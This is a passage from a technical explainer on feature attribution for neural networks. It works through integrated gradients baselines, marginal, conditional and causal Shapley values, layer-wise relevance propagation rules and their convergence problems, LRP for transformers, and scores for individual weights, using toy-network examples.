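If averages are allowed, however, other methods also satisfy the axioms. Suppose a network computes the smaller of x1 and x2, and we compare the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line between them. A method that averages over the two orders in which the features can be changed gives each feature 0.5, since neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". The axioms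 also don't specify the baseline. The scores (3, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1) for the small network all come from a method that satisfies every axiom above.

### Shapley values and absent features

The method that averages over orders comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's joint payoff among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over all possible orders of joining. For a network with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

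φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of features that excludes i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The payoff v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, and the factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For the absolute-difference network with baseline (0, 0), x2 contributed −1 in one order and +1 in the other, so its Shapley value is their average, 0, and x1's is 2. Integrated gradients gives 3 and −1 for the same network, input and baseline.

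*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions. It showed that six existing methods belonged to one class of additive explanations, and used results from game theory to show that the whole class has a unique solution. But the solution is unique only once we have defined v. A network can't run with x2 missing, so defining v requires a rule for what to put in its place.

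Marginal Shapley values fill in the absent features with values from the whole population, regardless of the values of the features that are present. Conditional Shapley values use only the cases in the population that share those values. For the small network, the average of each feature is 0. If X1 = 3, the average of X2 is 1.5, and if X2 = 1, the average of X1 is 1. This gives the following payoffs:

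| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| x1 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

With marginal payoffs, x1 adds 3 whether it joins first (from 0 to 3) or second (from −1 to 2), and x2 adds −1 either way, so the Shapley values are 3 and −1. With conditional payoffs, x1 adds 1.5 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, and x2 adds 0 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second. The Shapley values are the averages, 1.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

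The sign of x2's score changes because the two rules compare x2 = 1 with different values. The marginal rule compares it with the population average of 0. The score is negative because 1 is above average and the network subtracts x2. The conditional rule compares it with 1.5, the disturbance we expect once we know that x1 = 3. The actual disturbance is only 1, so more of the 3 must be signal, and the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2. The conditional score is x1/4 − x2/2, which is positive here but −0.25 at (1, 1).

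Computing exact Shapley values requires a payoff for every possible set of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of feature orders or sets. One such estimator, KernelSHAP, is a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the regression coefficients are Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, however, a fast algorithm computes the exact values.

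### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which rule for absent features is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal rule on causal grounds. The numbers we feed into a network cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real quantities they describe. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore keep the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as the marginal rule does.

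Janzing and colleagues' main example is a function that returns x1 and ignores x2. If the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, then at (1, 1) the conditional rule gives x2 a score of 0.25 because x2 carries information about x1. SHAP's original justification used the conditional rule, but the software approximated it with the marginal rule, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is the right one, and that researchers who tried to approximate the conditional rule more accurately were making the method worse.

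One objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the network on unrealistic inputs. If a loan table has columns for monthly and annual income, the rule combines one applicant's monthly income with another's annual income. Such combinations don't appear in the training data, so the network's output for them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional rule for this reason. However, the conditional rule is harder to use in practice because it requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other set.

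Chen and colleagues, who argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, tested both rules. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set up to ten features to the population average in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, but the test almost guarantees this result. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when we set that feature to its average. The test also holds the other features fixed, whereas real applicants can rarely change one feature without changing others.

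To study explanations of the data rather than the model, one experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because a dropped gene could still get credit through its correlation with a chosen one. With an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, the marginal scores spread the credit too. The choice of model can therefore settle some of the disagreement.

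Conditional scores can also change when the model doesn't. Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of features for a mortality model that did not use it, which gave the index a share of the attribution and reduced the other features' scores. They see a use for this when, for example, a bank excludes a sensitive feature from its model, because a high conditional score for that feature would suggest that the model relies on proxies for it. They acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could also find proxies.

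*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that absent features should respond as they would if someone intervened to set the present ones. The scores then depend on why the features are correlated. If the same heartbeat affects both recording channels, changing one channel's reading does not affect the other, so the scores are the marginal ones, 3 and −1. Suppose instead that X2 is a patient characteristic that raises the level of a disease marker X1. Setting X2 to 1 then raises the average of X1 to 1, so the payoff for x2 alone is 1 − 1 = 0. Setting X1 to 3 has no effect on X2, so the payoff for x1 alone is 3. The scores become 2.5 and −0.5, although the network and the data are the same in both cases.

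I think it is a mistake to look for a rule that is right for every question, but the marginal rule is the better default for questions about the network itself.

The marginal rule never credits a feature that the network ignores. The conditional rule makes better use of correlated features when the question is about the world, and only the causal version is suitable for questions about what would happen after a real change.

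### The comparison is part of the question

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy of these methods traces their differences to five choices: the rule for absent features, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the way a method perturbs inputs, and the quantity it passes back through the network. No method avoids all five. The results for the small network at (3, 1) show how much the comparison matters:

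| Method | Comparison | x1 | x2 | Work for d features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small change | 1 | −1 | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | All zeros | 3 | −1 | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | 3 | −1 | d + 1 runs |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
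| Marginal Shapley | Population, link between features broken | 3 | −1 | 2^d payoffs |
| Conditional Shapley | Population, link between features kept | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2^d payoffs, plus a model of how the features depend on each other |

Four methods agree on 3 and −1 because the network computes a linear function and zero is also the population average, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods reveals something about the model only if the same choices went into each method.

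Choosing a baseline means choosing the alternative in a "why" question. With (0, 0), the alternative is no signal and no disturbance, and with (1, 1) it is the same disturbance without the signal. An applicant could likewise ask to be compared with the average applicant or the average successful one, and the same feature could count against them in one comparison and for them in the other.

A black baseline gives every black pixel in an image a score of zero, because those pixels don't change along the path. This is a problem if the object is black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black as a natural absence of signal, but Sarpong and Commey consider it almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average baseline. Their checklist for published attributions includes the baseline, the rule for absent features, the exact output being explained and what counts as a feature.

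### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, which no word has, as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the all-zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word.

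In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients inside BERT, an older language model, to measure how much each token contributes to another token's representation within a layer. Integrated gradients needs a single number as output, but a representation is a list of numbers, so they used the size of its change from its baseline value. They scored the two main parts of a layer separately, combined the results, and checked them against scores for the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part, which mixes information between tokens, affected the agreement more than anything else they varied. The best baseline was the embedding of the token whose new representation they were explaining. But with that baseline, the token's contribution to itself is always zero, so they had to estimate it another way. Their check also tests only whether the scores are consistent with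 each other, and consistent scores could still be misleading.

Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for models that write long answers as largely an open problem. The output to explain could be the score of the next token, the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences or retrieved documents. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, occlusion takes about 1,000 runs of the model, and computing exact Shapley values is infeasible. If we group the prompt into ten sentences and replace absent ones with a fixed text, exact Shapley values take only 1,024 runs, but we no longer get separate scores for the words within a sentence.

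## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the network's layers, whereas most of the methods described so far treat the network as a function and ignore how its layers compute it. LRP divides the output among the neurons one layer down, then divides their shares among the neurons in the layer below, and so on until every input feature has a score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels count for or against an image classifier's decision.

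LRP is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed three methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. LRP explained 204 images per second, integrated gradients (with 25 gradients per image) about 6, and occlusion about 2.

### Passing the output back

A neuron's relevance is the share of the output assigned to it. The procedure has four steps:

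1. Run the network forwards and keep every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the output itself. In a classifier this is usually the raw score for one class, before the network converts the scores to probabilities.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum.
4. Add up what each lower neuron receives, and repeat from step 3 until the relevance reaches the features.

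If a_j is the activation of a lower neuron j, w_jk its weight into neuron k, and b_k the bias of k, then the sum entering k is z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k, and the basic rule is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k

In the small network that computes x1 − x2, the output at (3, 1) is h1 − h2 = 2 − 0, so h1 receives a relevance of 2 and h2 receives 0. The sum entering h1 is 3 − 1 = 2. Feature x1 contributes 3 to this sum and x2 contributes −1, so x1 receives (3/2) × 2 = 3 and x2 receives (−1/2) × 2 = −1.

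The relevance adds up to 2 at every layer. This property is called conservation, and Bach and colleagues define LRP by it, so any rule counts as LRP if each neuron passes on as much relevance as it receives. They warn that conservation doesn't guarantee sensible scores. For example, we could split h1's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives 1.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. These scores also add up to 2, but under this rule every feature of a one-layer model gets the same sign as the output, so no feature could count against a decision.

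### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

The scores 3 and −1 are also what gradient times input gives, and this is no accident. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, R_k = a_k c_k. For an active ReLU neuron, the activation a_k equals the sum z_k, so the two cancel in the basic rule:

R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk c_k (summing over active neurons k)

The factors c therefore follow the chain rule, which makes them the gradient of the output. So the basic rule is the same as gradient times input in any network built from linear layers and ReLUs. This remains true with max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several activations, if the largest activation receives all the relevance.

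The basic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the gradient. When Samek, Montavon and colleagues ran VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. A heatmap based on that gradient would flicker even though the network's prediction was fairly steady.

Biases break conservation, but the scores still equal gradient times input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2), which is 4 at (3, 1). The inputs get scores of 3 and −1, and the bias gets the other 2. Bach and colleagues allow users to spread the bias's share over the inputs. Here an even split would change the scores to 4 and 0, which restores the total but no longer shows that x2 lowered the output.

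### Rules that reduce noise

The basic rule can also produce enormous scores. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01, so the rule passes on 300 and −299. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k:

R_j = Σ_k a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

With ε = 0.99, this neuron passes on 3 and −2.99 instead. These total 0.01, so nearly all its relevance is lost. This loss is deliberate, since the neuron's inputs almost cancel. Neurons with large sums lose much less.

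The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing z⁺ and z⁻ for the positive and negative parts, it is

R_j = Σ_k (α · z⁺_jk / z⁺_k − β · z⁻_jk / z⁻_k) · R_k, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues give β the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. In the small network, x1 then gets all of h1's relevance of 2, and x2 gets 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, x1 gets 4 from h1 and x2 gets −2. This assumes we keep the basic rule for the output layer, where α = 2 would double the total because nothing contributes negatively.

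Early users chose α and β partly by how the heatmaps looked. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". However, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) found that these values worked well on one image classifier, gave overly sparse heatmaps on another, and produced a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits.

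The gamma rule favours positive weights without discarding negative ones. It multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance:

R_j = Σ_k a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik) · R_k

With γ = 1, the contributions to h1 become 6 and −1, which sum to 5, so the scores are (6/5) × 2 = 2.4 and (−1/5) × 2 = −0.4. As γ rises from 0 to infinity, the scores move continuously from the basic rule's (3, −1) to the positive-only rule's (2, 0).

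### A Taylor expansion at each neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition derives most of these rules from a single idea, the Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a reference point by its slopes there. In principle, we could expand the whole network around an input where its output is zero. But Bach and colleagues point out that a nearby input of this kind can look identical to the original image, and the resulting explanation gives little information.

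Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate expansion at each neuron. It assumes that the neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k c_k. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion has no higher-order terms, and input j receives

(a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

where ã is the reference point. Each rule corresponds to a choice of ã. The constant c for h1 is 1, so the shares of x1 and x2 are 3 − ã1 and ã2 − 1.

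The basic rule uses the reference point (0, 0). The positive-only rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's sum is zero, so x1 falls from 3 to 1 and the reference point is (1, 1). The gamma rule lowers both inputs, but it lowers x1 faster because its weight is positive. With γ = 1, the sum reaches zero at (0.6, 0.6). The w² rule uses the nearest point where the sum is zero, which is (2, 2). *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) sets out the reference points for several rules.

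| Rule, applied at h1 | Reference point | x1 | x2 | Usual place in an image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | The very top layers |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2.4 | −0.8 | Fully connected layers near the output |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.4 | Convolutional layers |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | Convolutional layers |
| α = 2, β = 1 | None in the theory | 4 | −2 | Convolutional layers |
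| w² | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | First layer, if inputs can be negative |

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend where to apply each rule. Users often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule on the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule on the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

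Choosing an LRP rule therefore means choosing a baseline, which integrated gradients also requires. But an LRP rule sets a different reference point for each neuron and each input, so it is harder to see what the comparison is.

The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that c_k is constant. This is exact at the output. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that it holds approximately in lower layers, because c_k depends on the activations only through nested sums that dilute their influence. Their argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't bound the error.

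DeepLIFT, a related method from 2017, requires the user to choose a baseline input. It runs the network on both the actual input and the baseline, then passes the difference between the two outputs back through the network. Its simpler version replaces the neuron's slope, which the gradient would use, with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. When x rises from 0 to 2 in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the sum entering the neuron falls by 2 and its activation falls by 1, a ratio of 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in output, whereas the basic rule gives 0.

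### The same function, wired differently

LRP propagates relevance backward layer by layer, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. For positive inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) equals x1. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the hidden activations are 4 and 1, and the output is 3.

The basic rule gives the first hidden neuron a relevance of 4 and the second −1. The first passes 3 to x1 and 1 to x2, and the second passes −1 to x2, so x2 ends up with 0. The positive-only rule gives the second neuron no relevance because its contribution is negative, so the first neuron receives the full relevance of 3. It splits this 3 to 1, giving 2.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2.

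So x2 receives a quarter of the relevance even though it cannot affect the output. The same rule would give x2 no relevance in a network that computed x1 with a single neuron. The basic rule avoids this problem in ReLU networks because its scores equal the input times the gradient, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Under the other rules, part of a score may reflect how the network is built rather than the function it computes.

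The problem also occurs outside toy networks. In *Fact or Artifact?*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on synthetic images containing two squares. The left square differed between the two classes and the right one was always the same, so only the left one could help classify the images. An ordinary layered network classified every image correctly, but the positive-only rule assigned the right square 52% of the relevance that fell on the two squares.

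Penalising large weights during training moved all of this relevance to the left square. This suggests that the original network did pass the right square's pixels through to the output. Those pixels raised the score by about the same amount in every image, so they help explain why the score is high but not why the network chose one class over the other.

### Losing the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) raised a more serious objection in *When Explanations Lie*. They showed that several rules lose information about the network's later layers, which distinguish between classes.

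The reason is easiest to see in a network with two neurons per layer. Suppose the positive-only rule passes 60% of each neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the split between left and right is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right neuron, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4, so by then it makes almost no difference where the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such non-negative steps converges to a single pattern, and the later layers can only change its overall size.

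They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. In one test they replaced the relevance at the final layer with random numbers, passed these back through the network, and measured how similar the results were for different random starts. A similarity of 1 means the starting numbers had no effect on the pattern. Every modified rule except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although α = 5 with β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The positive-only rule reached 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

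Another test compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. The converging methods produced almost identical maps for the two classes. For one image of a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative relevance can affect each other as they pass through its layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Their theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule at finite γ, where some negative contributions remain.

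They also tried the common combination of the basic rule on the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule on the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the later layers could then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

The method's developers accept that some of their rules distinguish poorly between classes. Samek, Arras and colleagues say the positive-only rule is not selective enough for typical image classifiers. They still suggest trying it first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no settings to tune, and report that it worked best on a model that answers questions about images.

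Another remedy, from Samek, Montavon and colleagues, is to change the output being explained. A raw class score can respond to several kinds of object. In a picture with a car and a locomotive, both contributed to the score for "passenger car". When they instead explained the log-odds of that class against all the others, the locomotive's relevance became negative.

This is a good reason to define the output carefully, but it doesn't solve the problem shown by the theorem, because a better starting pattern won't help if the lower layers turn every starting pattern into the same one. The car and locomotive result is still compatible with what Sixt and colleagues found on VGG-16, because the two objects occupy different regions. It is much weaker evidence that the details within each object are correct.

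*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these heatmaps show the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each input. This would explain how maps that barely react to changes in the weights have still helped people find spurious correlations. It would also mean giving up the original claim that each pixel's number is its share of the output.

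### Transformers

The rules above assume that a contribution is an activation times a fixed weight. This isn't true in the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. These layers replace each token's representation with a weighted average over many tokens. To compute the weights, the network multiplies representations together to get a score for each pair of tokens, then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the representations being averaged therefore depend on the input.

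Normalisation layers rescale each token's representation to a standard size, so doubling the representation leaves the layer's output unchanged. For any function with this property, gradient times input gives scores that add up to zero, however large the output is. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in transformers.

Researchers had already handled products of activations in LSTMs, an older type of network for text, where a "gate" between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Some gave all the relevance to the signal, while others split it between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that giving all of it to the signal worked best in standard LSTMs. Early work on transformers applied LRP to only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*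 (2019) used LRP to score attention heads but did not propagate relevance all the way to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some later implementations still left out the layers between the attention layers.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) supplied rules for the whole transformer. For attention's weighted average of values, it first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, as the basic rule does, and then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value. Suppose attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 multiply values of 4 and −4. The terms are 3 and −1, and the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and value get −0.5 each.

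AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion for softmax. If x_i is a score, s_i the resulting attention weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives relevance x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j). This rule doesn't always conserve total relevance. In the example, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 have relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. If these weights came from scores of 1.1 and 0, the rule would give the scores relevances of about 0.82 and 0, so about 0.18 is lost. For normalisation, AttnLRP treats the layer as a fixed rescaling and passes the relevance through unchanged.

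Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and found it more faithful to the models than the alternatives. But splitting products equally makes the scores depend again on how the network is implemented. If a network computes a·b·c by multiplying a and b first, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each, whereas if it multiplies b and c first, a gets half. Some transformers leave out softmax so that they can multiply in a different order. *Revisiting LRP* identified another problem with earlier rules, which ignored the part of the network that encodes each token's position. This loses relevance and breaks conservation.

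#### One set of rules for many architectures

AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of for whole layers. New architectures mostly recombine the same operations. Rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 computation steps in 15 models for text, images and audio.

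The main difficulty was that software for computing gradients records each operation but keeps only the numbers needed for the gradient. The gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software may discard both, although LRP needs them to divide up the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore postpones this step, continues back through the network until it finds numbers from which it can recompute a and b, and then divides up the relevance.

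To test the relevance scores, Lee and Millan Arias blurred images a piece at a time, starting with the most relevant pieces, and recorded how fast the network's output score fell. They then repeated this starting with the least relevant pieces. The area between the two curves is large if the method ranks the pieces well. On 1,000 images and a vision transformer, the area was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP, 0.10 for integrated gradients, −0.003 for gradient times input and −0.02 for a random ranking. On VGG-16, it was 1.77 for DynamicLRP, 1.69 for an established LRP program and 1.50 for SmoothGrad.

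The propagation rules clearly matter, since gradient times input did hardly better than chance on the transformer. But Lee and Millan Arias tuned them. For the vision transformer, they set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer, which gives almost the positive-only rule, and to 0.001 in the linear layers, which gives almost the basic rule. They also skipped softmax.

The text results are harder to interpret. In two models that answer questions by marking a passage, the most relevant token lay inside the marked passage 97% and 99% of the time. A method that highlighted only the model's answer would score 100% on this test without explaining why the model chose it.

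#### Work from 2026

Several papers from 2026 use LRP as part of another method. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes AttnLRP scores for tokens as a model runs, aiming to reduce false statements about images. *CRANE* (2026) uses relevance to look for neurons that serve a particular language. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, assign relevance to whole paths through a network and scale the total to 1, which makes groups of neurons in different layers comparable. In the small network at (3, 1), the path from x1 through h1 would get 1.5 and the path from x2 through h1, −0.5.

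*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) turns LRP into a global score by averaging each feature's absolute relevance over many cases, and treats this score as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. The two can disagree when features have different scales. In the two-variable example, the average squared gradient is 1 for both features, but the average absolute relevance under the basic rule is about 1.13 for X1 and 0.80 for X2, because X1 varies more.

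### What relevance maps have found

Samek, Arras and colleagues recount the best-known discovery made with LRP. Heatmaps showed that a competition-winning model relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses, because the tag appeared in many of the horse pictures. Its test accuracy was high because the test pictures had the tag too. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

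Finding a shortcut like this by looking through thousands of heatmaps one at a time would take luck. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, which is practical because LRP is fast, then puts the heatmaps in a standard form and sorts them into clusters. An analyst can then inspect a few clusters, and one in which the relevance always falls in the same corner would stand out. The analyst can easily check the shortcut by removing the tag and seeing whether the prediction changes.

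Samek, Arras and colleagues also applied LRP to a model that answers questions about pictures of simple objects with 93% accuracy. For each question, they recorded the three words with the highest relevance. In questions about whether two objects had the same shape, the most frequent of these words was "shape" with LRP, and "object", "the" and "thing" with gradient times input. The LRP words make more sense to a human reader, but that doesn't prove the model relied on them.

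Heatmaps can also suggest false discoveries. Landt-Hayen and colleagues had earlier trained a network to recognise El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from maps of sea temperature. The network processed each map column by column, and the highest relevance fell on the passage between South Africa and Antarctica, far from the Pacific. A climate scientist might have mistaken this for an unknown long-distance connection.

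To check, the researchers built synthetic images with a barrier of missing data, like a land mass, with a narrow gap in it. The gap contained nothing useful, yet it got the highest relevance when the network read the images column by column. Columns that crossed the barrier had few valid points, so the relevance for the whole column was concentrated in the gap. When the researchers fed in the valid points in pieces of equal size, the bright spot in the gap disappeared. The bright spot in the ocean passage was therefore probably an artefact as well.

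## Attributing an output to weights and internal components

Layer-wise relevance propagation scores every neuron on its way back to the inputs, so it can also show which internal units an output depended on. People who want to repair, shrink or understand a network need this kind of attribution, because a pixel's score doesn't show which part of the network to examine. But scores for weights and units are harder to interpret than scores for inputs that have a meaning outside the network, such as an applicant's debt, because a weight means something only in combination with other weights.

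### What a single weight means

A network's weights don't have fixed meanings the way regression coefficients do, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a regression, only one set of coefficients gives the same predictions, unless some columns duplicate others.

For example, we can swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, without changing the output, so which neuron we call "first" is arbitrary. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders. We can also rescale any ReLU neuron, as we did with h1 earlier, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that swapping works with every activation function, but rescaling fails for S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid. *Hidden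 symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways in which ReLU networks can have further symmetries. The simplest case I can think of is a neuron that no input ever activates, so its outgoing weights can take any value.

A score for a weight should at least be the same in two networks that differ only by rescaling. The size of the weight fails this test, while the weight times its gradient passes. Take the small network that computes x1 − x2 at the input (3, 1), and let c = 10 for the hidden neuron h1:

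| Weight | Value before | Value after | Gradient before | Gradient after | Weight × gradient, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | −10 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The products for the two incoming weights add up to the product for the outgoing one. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves that this holds at every hidden neuron in ReLU networks. Each product also equals the relevance that the basic propagation rule sends along that connection.

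Weight times gradient estimates how much the output would fall if we set the weight to zero. For the weight from x2 to h1, the estimate of −1 is exact, since removing the weight raises the output from 2 to 3. For the weight from x1 to h1, the estimate is 3, but the output falls by only 2 because h1 switches off when its sum reaches zero.

Rescaling can change the results of pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting the parts that seem to matter least. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) pruned an image classifier by weight size. When they first rescaled its neurons at random, pruning deleted different weights and accuracy dropped sharply. They proposed scoring each weight by multiplying the weights along every path through the network that contains it, then adding up the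 absolute values of these products. Rescaling cannot change this score. On the original network, pruning by this score gave the same accuracy as pruning by weight size when they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights.

Scores for whole neurons can have the same defect. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, studied a method that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most. After rescaling, the neurons it kept overlapped with its original choice barely more than a random selection would (0.35, compared with about 0.33 by chance). Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights made the choice identical every time.

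### Scores from connection weights

The oldest scores for neural networks use only the weights. Garson proposed one in 1991, and Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared several methods on simulated data. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) gives the two best-known formulas for a network with one hidden layer. If w_ij is the weight from feature i to hidden neuron j, and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the output, then

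Garson score of i = Σ_j |w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j|

Olden score of i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Olden's score keeps the sign of each contribution, and *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports that it outperformed Garson's in various simulations. In Garson's formula, v_j, the weight from hidden neuron j to the output, cancels out of the numerator and denominator. A hidden neuron with almost no effect on the output therefore counts as much as any other.

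Rescaling doesn't change Olden's or Garson's scores, but both can still be misleading. For the network that computes x1 − x2, Olden's scores are 2 and −2, although the true slopes are 1 and −1. For the network that computes the absolute difference, Olden's scores are both 0, although the output depends only on these two features. Garson's scores are 1 for both features in both networks.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that Olden's method ignores biases and activation functions, so it counts both hidden neurons even though only one is active at a time. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) considers connection-weight scores unlikely to work well in deeper networks because an inactive neuron's outgoing weights have no effect.

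### Removing and replacing components

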